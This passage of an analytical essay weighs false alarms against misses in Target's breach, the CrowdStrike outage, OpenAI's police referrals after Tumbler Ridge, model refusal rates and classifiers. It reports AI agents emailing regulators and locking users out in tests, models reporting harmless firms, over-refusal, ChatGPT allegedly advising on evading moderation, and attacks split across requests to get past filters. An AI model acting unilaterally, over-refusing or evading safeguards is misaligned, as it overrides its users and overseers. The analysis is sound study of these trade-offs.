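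Accounts conflict on why nobody did so. Businessweek reported that a team in Bangalore received the alerts and passed them to headquarters in Minneapolis. A Target spokeswoman said that staff had evaluated some of the intruders' activity and "determined that it did not warrant immediate follow up". According to the Financial Institution Plaintiffs, however, nobody was monitoring FireEye's alerts, because Target had not connected the product to the system that notified its staff. If the plaintiffs are right, tired analysts did not cause that failure.

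Staff did see other warnings, including a 25 November alert about an account trying to reach every till in one store. An employee wrote afterwards, "Funny thing was that this one looked kinda suspicious to me," which suggests that most such alerts did not look suspicious. FireEye's alerts also carried the generic label "malware.binary", and the experts thought Target probably received hundreds like it a day. They were outsiders and were guessing, so alert fatigue is a plausible but unproven explanation for Target's inaction.

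The banks' brief offers more direct evidence that Target feared disruption. It states that in October Target disabled some features of its Symantec antivirus software until after Black Friday, and restricted changes to its computer systems until January. It also says that when the antivirus software detected password-stealing malware on 26 November, Target delayed necessary changes to avoid disrupting Cyber Monday, a major day for online sales. This is one side's account, though the banks cited internal documents and testimony. The theft left the tills running normally, so it was easier to miss than a till failure would have been in the busiest week of the year.

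Better information could have spared Target much of this trade-off. In August 2013, a consultancy recommended whitelisting, in which a computer runs only programs on an approved list. This suits tills because they need only a few programs, so almost any unfamiliar program is suspicious. An unfamiliar program on an office laptop may just be a new spreadsheet tool. Target gave the recommendation low priority, which its chief information officer, Beth Jacob, acknowledged after the breach was a "miss".

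### The cost of the breach

Target (2017) reported that the breach had cost it $292 million, of which insurers paid $90 million. This total excludes the banks' own losses from fraud and replacing cards, except where Target compensated them.

Jacob resigned in March 2014 and the chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, in May. The BBC's *Target's chief executive resigns* also mentioned a difficult expansion into Canada, and a former senior executive told Fortune (2014) that the breach was "simply the tip of the spear". After Steinhafel left, Target recorded losses and charges of $5.1 billion on its Canadian business, about 25 times the net cost of the breach. The breach probably hastened his departure, but his case is weak evidence of how a chief executive would be treated for a miss alone.

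The banks' lawsuit depended partly on whether Target had acted or merely failed to act. Minnesota law generally imposes no duty to protect others from criminals, and Target relied on this rule in asking the court to dismiss the case. The federal district judge in Minnesota let the negligence claim proceed (*In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, 2014). The banks alleged that Target had purposely disabled a security feature, and he held that this allegation alone was enough to plead that Target's own conduct had created the risk. He had to assume the allegations were true at that stage, so he did not find that Target had actually disabled the feature.

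A retailer that never bought automatic blocking would have left the banks just as exposed, but the banks would have found it harder to accuse that retailer of taking any action that harmed them. The ruling therefore gives companies a reason to leave automatic blocking on once they have it but also, less usefully, a reason not to buy it. Inaction still carries some legal risk, because the judge also counted Target's alleged failure to heed warnings and found support for a duty of care in a state law on card data.

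### An outage caused by the defence

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update to Falcon, its protective software, and millions of Windows computers stopped working. This was an error of commission, but it came from a fault in the defensive tool itself rather than a false positive. Falcon had not mistaken a harmless program for an attack, so changing its detection threshold would not have kept the computers running.

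The outage still matters for automatic blocking because it resembled what would happen if security software isolated every computer in a company at once. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. According to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), Delta put its lost revenue and extra costs at $500 million, while a lawyer for CrowdStrike said the company's liability should be less than $10 million. If Delta's disputed figure is right, the airline lost more in a few days than Target spent on its breach in three years. An employee whose laptop goes down can borrow another, but not if every laptop in the building is down. The harm from needless isolations can therefore rise much faster than their number, and a ratio of 50 to one that is right for a single machine may be badly wrong for a thousand.

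Delta accused CrowdStrike of failing to test the update before sending it worldwide, according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. Security companies have reason to release updates quickly, since customers may be exposed to a new attack until the update against it arrives. But they can try an update on a small share of computers first, which delays protection for the rest by hours and limits the damage if the update is faulty.

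In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence by CrowdStrike, Reuters reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). In June 2025, however, a federal court dismissed passengers' class action against CrowdStrike because federal law overrides state-law claims related to airline services, according to Business Wire's *U.S. District Court Dismisses Class Action Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. The passengers appealed a week later, and the *Commitments and Contingencies* section of a CrowdStrike filing lists the appeal as pending.

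Delta also faces claims from its own customers. Caulder (2026), in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*, reported in January that a federal judge had let them pursue some that the court had earlier dismissed. The US government closed its investigation of the disruption at Delta in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a $5 million share of United's losses, the only share that United says an insurer refused to pay.

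These cases leave open how much of the harm CrowdStrike will pay for. Its error was highly visible because customers' computers failed around the world at the same time, and customers soon knew whose update was responsible. When security software misses an attack, the company that makes it can usually blame the criminals or a customer who ignored an alert.

### Containment by AI agents

An AI agent can do much of an analyst's work on an alert. It can read the logs, check what the computer normally does and decide whether the activity looks like an intrusion. The added evidence raises d′, and alerts spend less time waiting. Whether the agent should also isolate the computer without approval is a separate decision.

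If Axelsson's office had 100 false alarms and two real ones a day, an agent that dismissed 95% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones would cut the security officer's alerts from 102 a day to about seven, and raise the share that are real from 2% to 28%. The officer could check them in less than two hours. The agent would wrongly dismiss about 37 intrusions a year, but without the agent, an officer who had time for only 32 alarms a day would miss about 500.

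If the agent isolated computers by itself at the same error rates, it would do so needlessly about 1,800 times a year. In an office with a couple of dozen users, that is more than once a week for each of them. Acting alone could still be right at some hours, according to the formula for automatic isolation. When the officer is at her desk and an intruder would do only one unit of damage during the short wait for her, the agent should be 48% sure before acting alone, so at 28% it should ask. At night, when an intruder might do 10 units of damage before she sees the alert, 9% is enough, so the agent should act.

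The company should also set a separate threshold for each action. Reconnecting a laptop takes minutes, so an agent can isolate one on fairly weak evidence. It should need stronger evidence to delete files, which may be irreversible unless the software keeps a copy, or to shut down a payment server, which stops sales. An agent that misclassifies a harmless software update on one computer is likely to misclassify it on all of them, so a limit on how many machines it may isolate without approval would guard against an outage on the scale of CrowdStrike's.

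Error rates from a test may not hold during an attack, because an intruder who can put text into an email or a log can try to mislead an agent that reads it. Feedback is also one-sided, as in bail courts, because the company may never learn how many real intrusions the agent dismisses. To find out, people have to recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts.

Requiring approval helps only if the person who gives it can judge the case. An analyst who sees only an agent's conclusion, a hundred times a day, is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The analyst will probably end up approving every request or ignoring most of them.

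## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: when to call the police

Mistakenly blocking an office worker's laptop leaves them without it for a while, but wrongly reporting someone to the police may bring armed officers to their home. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to decide whether to take that risk in June 2025, when its automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

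OpenAI staff reviewed Van Rootselaar's account to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to make a referral, the company's term for a report to the police. She had described scenarios involving gun violence, and employees debated calling the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Staff banned her but made no referral. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning".

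On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, shot and killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13, and then herself (Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026)). Another 27 people were injured. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised in a local newspaper for not alerting the police in June.

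The ban was a middle course between reporting her and doing nothing, but it protected nobody because she opened another account. A ban can even make a threat harder to judge, because reviewers don't connect the user's later conversations with the banned account.

### From "planning" to "risk"

OpenAI's public statements show how its test for referring a case to the police changed. O'Leary's letter describes the June 2025 decision. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) sets out the policy as of August 2025, and *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the April 2026 version.

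| Part of the test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers must find | "credible and imminent planning" (June); "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (August) | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| Target, means and timing | Not mentioned | The user need not have discussed them |
| Who decides | A small team trained on OpenAI's usage policies | Trained reviewers, with a deeper investigation of serious cases and outside expertise in mental health and behaviour for difficult ones |
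| If a case meets the test | OpenAI "may" refer it | OpenAI notifies the police |

Reviewers can look for planning in what a user writes, but they have to estimate risk by judging what the user might do. Someone who describes shooting people but never mentions a place or a date could meet the risk standard without meeting the planning standard. The wording also changed from "serious physical harm" to "harm", and from "may refer" to "notify". All of these changes lower the threshold, at least as written. Using experts is a different kind of change, because it raises d′ and reduces both false alarms and misses if they can tell a violent fantasy or a novelist's research from a real plan.

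Both versions keep the word "imminent", which is hard to reconcile with this case, because Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the ban. Yet O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today". Perhaps reviewers now read "imminent" very loosely. But whoever made this judgement also knew about the killings, which makes it easier to see a threat in the earlier conversations. The statement would be more informative if OpenAI had also disclosed how many other accounts from June 2025 it would have referred to the police under the new criteria.

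At least part of the change to the criteria came before the shooting. O'Leary, writing 16 days after the killings, said the work with experts on refining the criteria began "several months ago". The rest looks like a reaction to the shooting, much as the Navy changed its rules after the attack on the Stark. Earlier deaths may also have played a role. The August 2025 post mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT in a crisis, and OpenAI was by then facing its first wrongful-death lawsuit.

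If the looser criteria already covered this account before February, rechecking old bans could have led to a referral in time. The letter is too vague about dates to establish whether they did.

O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. The threshold checks may matter as much as the referral criteria, because reviewers normally judge only the accounts the software flags.

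### What the plaintiffs allege

Families of the victims sued OpenAI in April 2026. In September, 30 more plaintiffs sued, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, and the province of British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. No court has yet tested the allegations.

The main allegation is that OpenAI had good information and chose not to act on it. According to the complaints, as described by Claims Journal (2026), the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", the safety team recommended telling the police, and the company's leaders vetoed this. The plaintiffs blame different people. The September complaints attribute the decision to Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist who runs OpenAI's global affairs team, and accuse executives of protecting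 the company's image (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The province blames Altman and other leaders, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI denies the allegations about Lehane, and Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision.

If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers recognised the threat and their superiors applied too high a threshold. If OpenAI is right, the people who assessed the conversations did not think they showed an imminent attack, so the failure to report was at least partly due to a lack of information. The company has also cited users' privacy. Losing privacy harms users, but a company known for reporting its customers may also lose them, which harms only the company. Both are reasons not to report, so the decision alone cannot show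 which of them influenced OpenAI, though internal emails might.

The plaintiffs also dispute that the ban was meaningful. They allege that Van Rootselaar followed OpenAI's instructions for opening a new account after losing the first, Futurism reported.

The victims and their families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, a claim about what ChatGPT did rather than what OpenAI failed to do. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on making 3D-printed guns, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively and that, by its count, ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also disputes that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. The shooter wrote that she disliked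 the new version and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

These figures help OpenAI against the charge that its product assisted her. They help less on whether to call the police, because a user who runs into 1,800 refusals has given a good deal of evidence about herself. The published total does not separate refusals before the ban from those after it, so it is unclear how much of this evidence the reviewers had in June 2025. The public may soon be able to assess some of it, because on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal all the conversations quoted in the complaints and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons.

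### A therapist's duty to warn

OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses, records and police are (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In a further motion, released with fewer redactions on 7 December, it argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police. It denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It has also denied a duty to warn in a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

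The therapist's duty comes from a killing in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist knows, or by the standards of the profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The state legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

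The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI has no such relationship with most of its hundreds of millions of users. But its staff had done something close to a therapist's assessment of this user when they looked at her conversations and considered whether she was dangerous enough to report. Even under the rule for therapists, the plaintiffs would probably have to show that she had threatened somebody identifiable. Press accounts of the June 2025 conversations mention gun violence but no named target.

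British Columbia argues, in part, that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe and "assumed the risk" when managers decided not to notify the police, according to passages quoted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). If a court accepted this, companies might take reports more seriously. But if the duty arises only from reviewing conversations, a competitor can avoid it by never reviewing any. The ruling against Target had a similar drawback, since it gave companies a reason not to buy automatic blocking. A duty to monitor would stop companies from avoiding responsibility by not reviewing conversations, but it would also make every company read more of what its users write.

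The province also claims, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The RCMP, Canada's national police, might have visited the house, looked for guns or alerted the school, or it might have found nothing to act on. In the Tarasoff case the psychologist did contact the police, but they released Poddar. Whether a call would have helped affects the threshold as well as liability, because the formula counts only the harm from a miss that a referral would have prevented.

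### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. That is more than 15 referrals a week. Based on the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it is roughly one referral that quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users.

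*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not give the outcomes of the referrals, the countries involved or a total for any earlier quarter. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how many of the people referred were harmless, or whether the new criteria increased referrals. OpenAI has promised a safety report with "relevant data" every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates.

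Police rarely learn of such conversations by asking OpenAI. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists only 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026. Police can ask about a person only after someone has given them a reason to suspect that person.

The same page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation over those six months. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, fines them if they knowingly fail to do so, and largely protects them from lawsuits over those reports, so they have little reason to withhold a doubtful one. The two totals are not directly comparable, because software can recognise a known image far more easily than an intention to kill. Still, a similar law on violent threats would probably push the number of referrals well above 200 a quarter.

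Even a full list of outcomes would leave some doubt. An arrest does not prove that the suspect would have attacked anyone. If police visit a user and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or there may never have been a threat.

### A calculation for 900 million users

Suppose that 90 of ChatGPT's 900 million users, or one in ten million, will commit a serious attack within a year unless somebody stops them, and that all 90 discuss it with ChatGPT. Suppose also that the automated system flags 80% of them and one in 10,000 other users. Reviewers then receive 72 real threats and 90,000 harmless accounts. The table shows what happens if they apply a strict test, apply a looser one, or refer every flagged account to the police.

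| Share of flagged accounts that reviewers refer | Real threats referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of threats, 1% of harmless accounts | 58 | 900 | 6% |
| 90% of threats, 3% of harmless accounts | 65 | 2,700 | 2.3% |
| All | 72 | 90,000 | 0.08% |

The first row comes to about 240 referrals a quarter. That is near OpenAI's published total, but the match depends on the assumptions, and none of the rates comes from the company. The first row's rates are not pessimistic, since the software and the reviewers together refer only one harmless user in a million while catching 64% of the attackers. In the bell-curve model, that requires a d′ of about 5.1, compared with the 4.8 that Axelsson's intrusion detector needed. Even with evidence that good, 94% of the people OpenAI reported would be harmless.

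That might be acceptable. The 958 referrals in the first row do more good than harm if a miss is at least 16 times as bad as a needless referral, and a miss can mean eight deaths. But the average is a poor guide to where to set the threshold, because a looser test adds weaker cases. Moving from the first row to the second refers about seven more attackers and 1,800 more harmless people, or 250 for each additional attacker. If police stop only a quarter of the attackers reported to them, 1,000 more harmless people are referred for each additional attack prevented. Referring everything would add about 12,000 harmless people for each further attacker reported.

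These results depend heavily on the base rate. With 900 future attackers instead of 90, reviewers who referred 80% of the flagged threats and 0.42% of the flagged harmless accounts would produce the same 958 referrals, but 60% of them would be real. Someone who knows only the total cannot tell the two situations apart. OpenAI has met this difficulty in its work on mental health, and warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that when the relevant conversations are extremely rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers.

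### People whom a company reports by mistake

To support its claim about disrupting plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and ordered to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

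The referral may have saved a child if the man meant what he wrote, but if he didn't, he lost almost two months of freedom because of it. The lawyer's objection is sound either way, because the chatbot's replies could help show whether it and the man were writing a story or whether it was encouraging him. Sending the whole exchange would give the police better evidence without requiring OpenAI to report anyone else.

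Google provides a clearer example of a mistaken report. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's infected groin for a doctor to examine. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse. The police investigated the father and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account, the New York Times reported in 2022. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group that has long opposed the scanning of private messages and files, treated the case as a warning about such systems.

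A police visit can end much worse than this. In 2020 an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, after someone who knew her asked the police to check that she was safe. The officer said she had come towards him with a knife, and prosecutors did not charge him. Such deaths are rare, but if a company reports more people in distress, the police will make more of these visits.

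People who hear about police referrals may stop confiding in the chatbot. More than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. In August 2025, OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of these conversations. But a suicidal person may also be furious with somebody, and can't know how a reviewer will interpret a message about both.

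Justice William Clark raised this objection to the therapist's duty in his dissent in the Tarasoff case. He feared that patients would avoid treatment or hold back in it, and that violence would increase as a result. He also expected psychiatrists who could be sued for failing to warn to make defensive decisions in the sense used earlier, settling doubts in whatever way protected themselves. The economist Griffin Edwards tested the prediction about violence in 2014 by comparing American states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Other differences between the states could explain some of this, and people may not treat a chatbot as they treat a therapist. But the estimate counts against assuming that a duty to warn must save lives.

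Most of these harms are hard to see from outside. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) does not mention police referrals among the actions users can challenge. A successful appeal could restore an account but could not undo a police visit. People who decide not to ask for help have nothing to appeal and leave no record. By contrast, the families of the eight murder victims know what happened to their relatives and that OpenAI had flagged the killer.

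Those families want the courts to hold OpenAI's leaders to account. Someone speaking for their side told NPR that these leaders "should not be trusted" with such a powerful product (Michigan Public (2026)). The families' case against the company is stronger than a general case for scanning conversations, because OpenAI's staff had already read what Van Rootselaar wrote when the company decided whether to call the police. A call would have further reduced her privacy and exposed her to a police visit, but it would not have required the company to search anyone else's messages. One can therefore oppose mass scanning and still think that reviewers who have found a serious threat should report it. These positions become harder to combine if courts punish only the failure to report, because companies then have good reason both to scan more and to report more.

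OpenAI has also introduced responses that do less harm when mistaken, so the threshold formula allows them on weaker evidence. Since July 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent may know whether the child is writing a story or has access to a gun, which a reviewer in another country can only guess. In October the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations with users who seem fixated on hurting someone. Ending the conversation spares a harmless user a police visit, but it cuts off anyone who was using the conversation to calm down.

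## AI models that decide whether to refuse or intervene

ChatGPT's training and the filters around it determine which requests get help, without OpenAI's staff reading each request first. Many models also work as agents, which read files, send emails and run programs for a user. An agent that finds signs of fraud or danger can carry on, stop work, tell its user or contact someone outside.

A model makes a false positive when it refuses a harmless request and a miss when it helps with a dangerous one. As with a parole board, the miss comes from acting, while the false positive looks like inaction. A chemistry student who gets no answer will probably try another model or open a textbook, and nobody else will hear about it. If a model helps somebody build a bomb, prosecutors may read the conversation out in court. The expected sanction is therefore much larger for a miss, which gives developers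 a reason to make their models refuse too often.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published instructions for its models, lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to people. But OpenAI also expects businesses that restrict their users too much to be less competitive, which would give them a reason to restrict less.

### How training sets the threshold

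Developers train a model on example conversations in which dangerous requests are refused and harmless ones are answered. They rarely specify a probability at which the model should refuse, but adding more refusals to the examples generally lowers its threshold for refusing. The features the model learns to use determine d′, its ability to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the refusals used in training into a stock statement that the model cannot help and an explanation of why. Training on the stock statements made models react to superficial cues, such as the word "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and seldom made the models less safe. This improved d′, the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than shifting their threshold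 for refusing. The experiments included no model above 80 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may respond differently.

The usual tests of over-refusal score each prompt separately. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that they can measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, but not whether a small change of wording would have produced an answer. Refusals that depend on wording hurt honest users more than malicious ones, because an attacker has good reason to keep rephrasing, while an honest user may give up after one refusal.

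Some misses happen even though the system detected the threat, so a better threshold or better information would not prevent them. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes a method for languages in which safety training works badly. A classifier reads the model's internal activity, and if it detects a harmful request, the method strengthens the pattern that normally leads to a refusal. In Google's Gemma, most of the remaining misses were requests that the classifier had labelled harmless, and a better threshold would fix most of those. In Alibaba's Qwen, the classifier had usually detected the harmful request, but the model answered anyway.

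### Both error rates, measured

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a report on its tests with each major release. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives both error rates for several models. Testers sent dangerous and harmless requests on 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages. They tested each model alone and then with the system prompt from Anthropic's website, a standing text that includes safety instructions.

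| Model | Dangerous requests helped: model alone | Dangerous requests helped: with system prompt | Harmless requests refused: model alone | Harmless requests refused: with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt reduced misses and increased wrongful refusals in all four models. For Opus 5, the rates imply a d′ of about 4.9 without the prompt and 4.8 with it. The prompt therefore moved the model's threshold for refusing but barely changed how well it distinguished the two kinds of request.

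For Fable 5.1, the prompt prevented about 49 harmful answers per 1,000 dangerous requests and caused about three wrongful refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. But harmless requests are far more common than dangerous ones. If one sensitive request in 1,000 is dangerous, the prompt causes about 70 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer it prevents. In that case, the prompt is worth using only if a harmful answer is at least 70 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

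That is easy to believe of bomb instructions, but less so of some answers that Anthropic counted as harmful under its deliberately strict grading. In one such answer, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but described how to inject more safely. Someone who is going to inject anyway may be better off with that answer.

Comparisons between models can hide the trade-off. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. Wrongful refusals ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%, with the highest rate from Airavata, an open model for Hindi, which still helped with 11.7% of the harmful requests.

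A lack of correlation between the two error rates across models does not mean that a developer can make a model refuse less without risk. Differences in threshold push the two rates in opposite directions, while differences in d′ push them in the same direction, so these effects can cancel out and leave no correlation.

*BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often Claude models refused to engage when asked to screen biological sequences for hazards. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the benign sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. The implied d′ is about 1.3 for Sonnet 5 and 2.2 for Opus 4.8. Counting only the refused toxins might make Sonnet 5 look safer, although the difference between 83% and 76% may be due to chance. Haiku 4.5 never refused to engage, so its refusal rate doesn't show whether it could recognise a toxin.

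The trade-off between false alarms and misses is easy to see when models have similar discriminability (d′). *RefusalBench* (2025) tested whether models decline questions that the documents they are given cannot answer, which is a different skill from recognising danger. GPT-4o wrongly declined 62.8% of the answerable questions and missed 4.3% of the unanswerable ones, while o4-mini wrongly declined 17.8% and missed 21.5%. These results imply a d′ between 1.4 and 1.7 for both models, so most of the difference between them comes from their thresholds for declining.

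### Filters around the model

Developers can also place a separate classifier between the user and the model. It scores each exchange and blocks those above an explicitly chosen cut-off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version that wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam but 26% of those in a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms while resisting attacks equally well, which suggests that poor discriminability caused many of the errors.

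Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives when it released Fable 5 in 2026. The model could have helped somebody develop a biological weapon, so the company blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. A less capable model answered the blocked questions instead. A harmless user loses only the difference in quality between the two answers, so weaker evidence can justify this fallback than an outright refusal.

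In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier. The company said the new version was better at distinguishing benign from risky questions and also let more through. It did not publish a miss rate for either version, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from accepting more risk.

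Users noticed these false positives and shared examples online, even though more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, as Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* recounts. A filter that blocks a whole subject gives thousands of people the same complaint, which is harder to overlook than a single student who gets no answer.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity because the new model was better at hacking, which makes a miss more harmful. The company also lets the model look for security holes in source code but not in compiled programs, because it judges that the base rate of attackers is higher among people who search compiled programs.

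Filters have trouble detecting attacks that are split across several requests. Testers from the firm Trajectory Labs divided hacking tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. In four of ten such sessions they produced a working attack, each time with help from a weaker model. A lower threshold for blocking would have caught these requests, but it would also have blocked people who ask the same things for ordinary reasons.

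### An agent that wrote to the regulator

In May 2025, Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 managed information for a simulated drug company. The model found documents showing that executives planned to hide 55 serious side effects from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The simulated user had asked only a simple, loosely related question. Before the user could intervene, the model emailed the FDA and a government inspector, and copied in a financial regulator and a news organisation. Its system prompt included the instruction to "act boldly in service of your values". In other tests with similar prompts, it locked users out of computer systems.

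Anthropic searched 414 test transcripts for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found them in 58 transcripts for Opus 4, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. Opus 4's actions were also often more extreme.

Anthropic wrote that such reporting was perhaps appropriate in principle but could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. This report misfired in one sense, because the fraud was invented. With a working email account, the model would have sent the FDA a detailed accusation about a drug trial that never took place.

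The programmer Simon Willison warned that the model "will actively snitch on you" if told to take initiative and then shown atrocious behaviour. In the scenario, the model had judged the fraud correctly, so people were reacting to the reporting rather than to an error. A model that quietly filed the false data would probably have attracted less attention. Sanctions therefore push developers towards models that do less, by refusing requests that look dangerous and staying silent about users who do.

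Later tests produced clearer false positives. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model simulates users and workplaces for the model under test and another scores the result. Anthropic used it to test 14 models on 111 scenarios. Some models tried to report companies even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have followed the pattern of a whistleblower story more than they weighed the harm. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the judging models may share biases with the models they judge, so the scores call for some caution.

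Anthropic now counts whistleblowing as misaligned behaviour. In the tests of Fable 5.1, a lower whistleblowing score is better, whether or not the accusation was well founded. The same tests penalise a model for leaving out facts that its user would find important, but no measure penalises it for failing to alert anyone else. Training a model to improve these scores would make it less likely to report anything, including real crimes.

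### Two sets of instructions

Anthropic also trains Claude on a long document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version describes excessive caution as a real risk and says that failing to help usually does some harm. It tells the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best response to all of them. Some help is so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a million intends harm. By the threshold formula, this means that helping a malicious sender must be at least about a million times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one. When little harm is possible, the model may help even if most senders have bad intentions.

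OpenAI likewise tells its models to assume good intentions and never to refuse unless their instructions require it. However, it relies more on ranked rules, and if two of the highest-ranking rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. This default is predictable, but it settles the conflict without comparing the harm from acting with the harm from not acting.

Both companies come close to forbidding drastic intervention. OpenAI bars its models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" and gives whistleblowing as an example. The models may not report users to the police, though OpenAI's human reviewers may, and considered doing so before Tumbler Ridge. An agent may not even message a user's colleague on its own initiative to settle a quarrel. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it does not train models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good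 for society.

Anthropic's constitution allows that reporting severe misconduct could be right in principle once a model has exhausted other options. For now, it tells Claude to rule out unauthorised reports because the model's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could be very harmful, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may raise concerns, suggest alternatives or decline to continue. The constitution also holds Claude more responsible for harm it causes than for harm it fails to prevent, a distinction similar to the doctrine of doing and allowing.

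### The argument for rarely intervening

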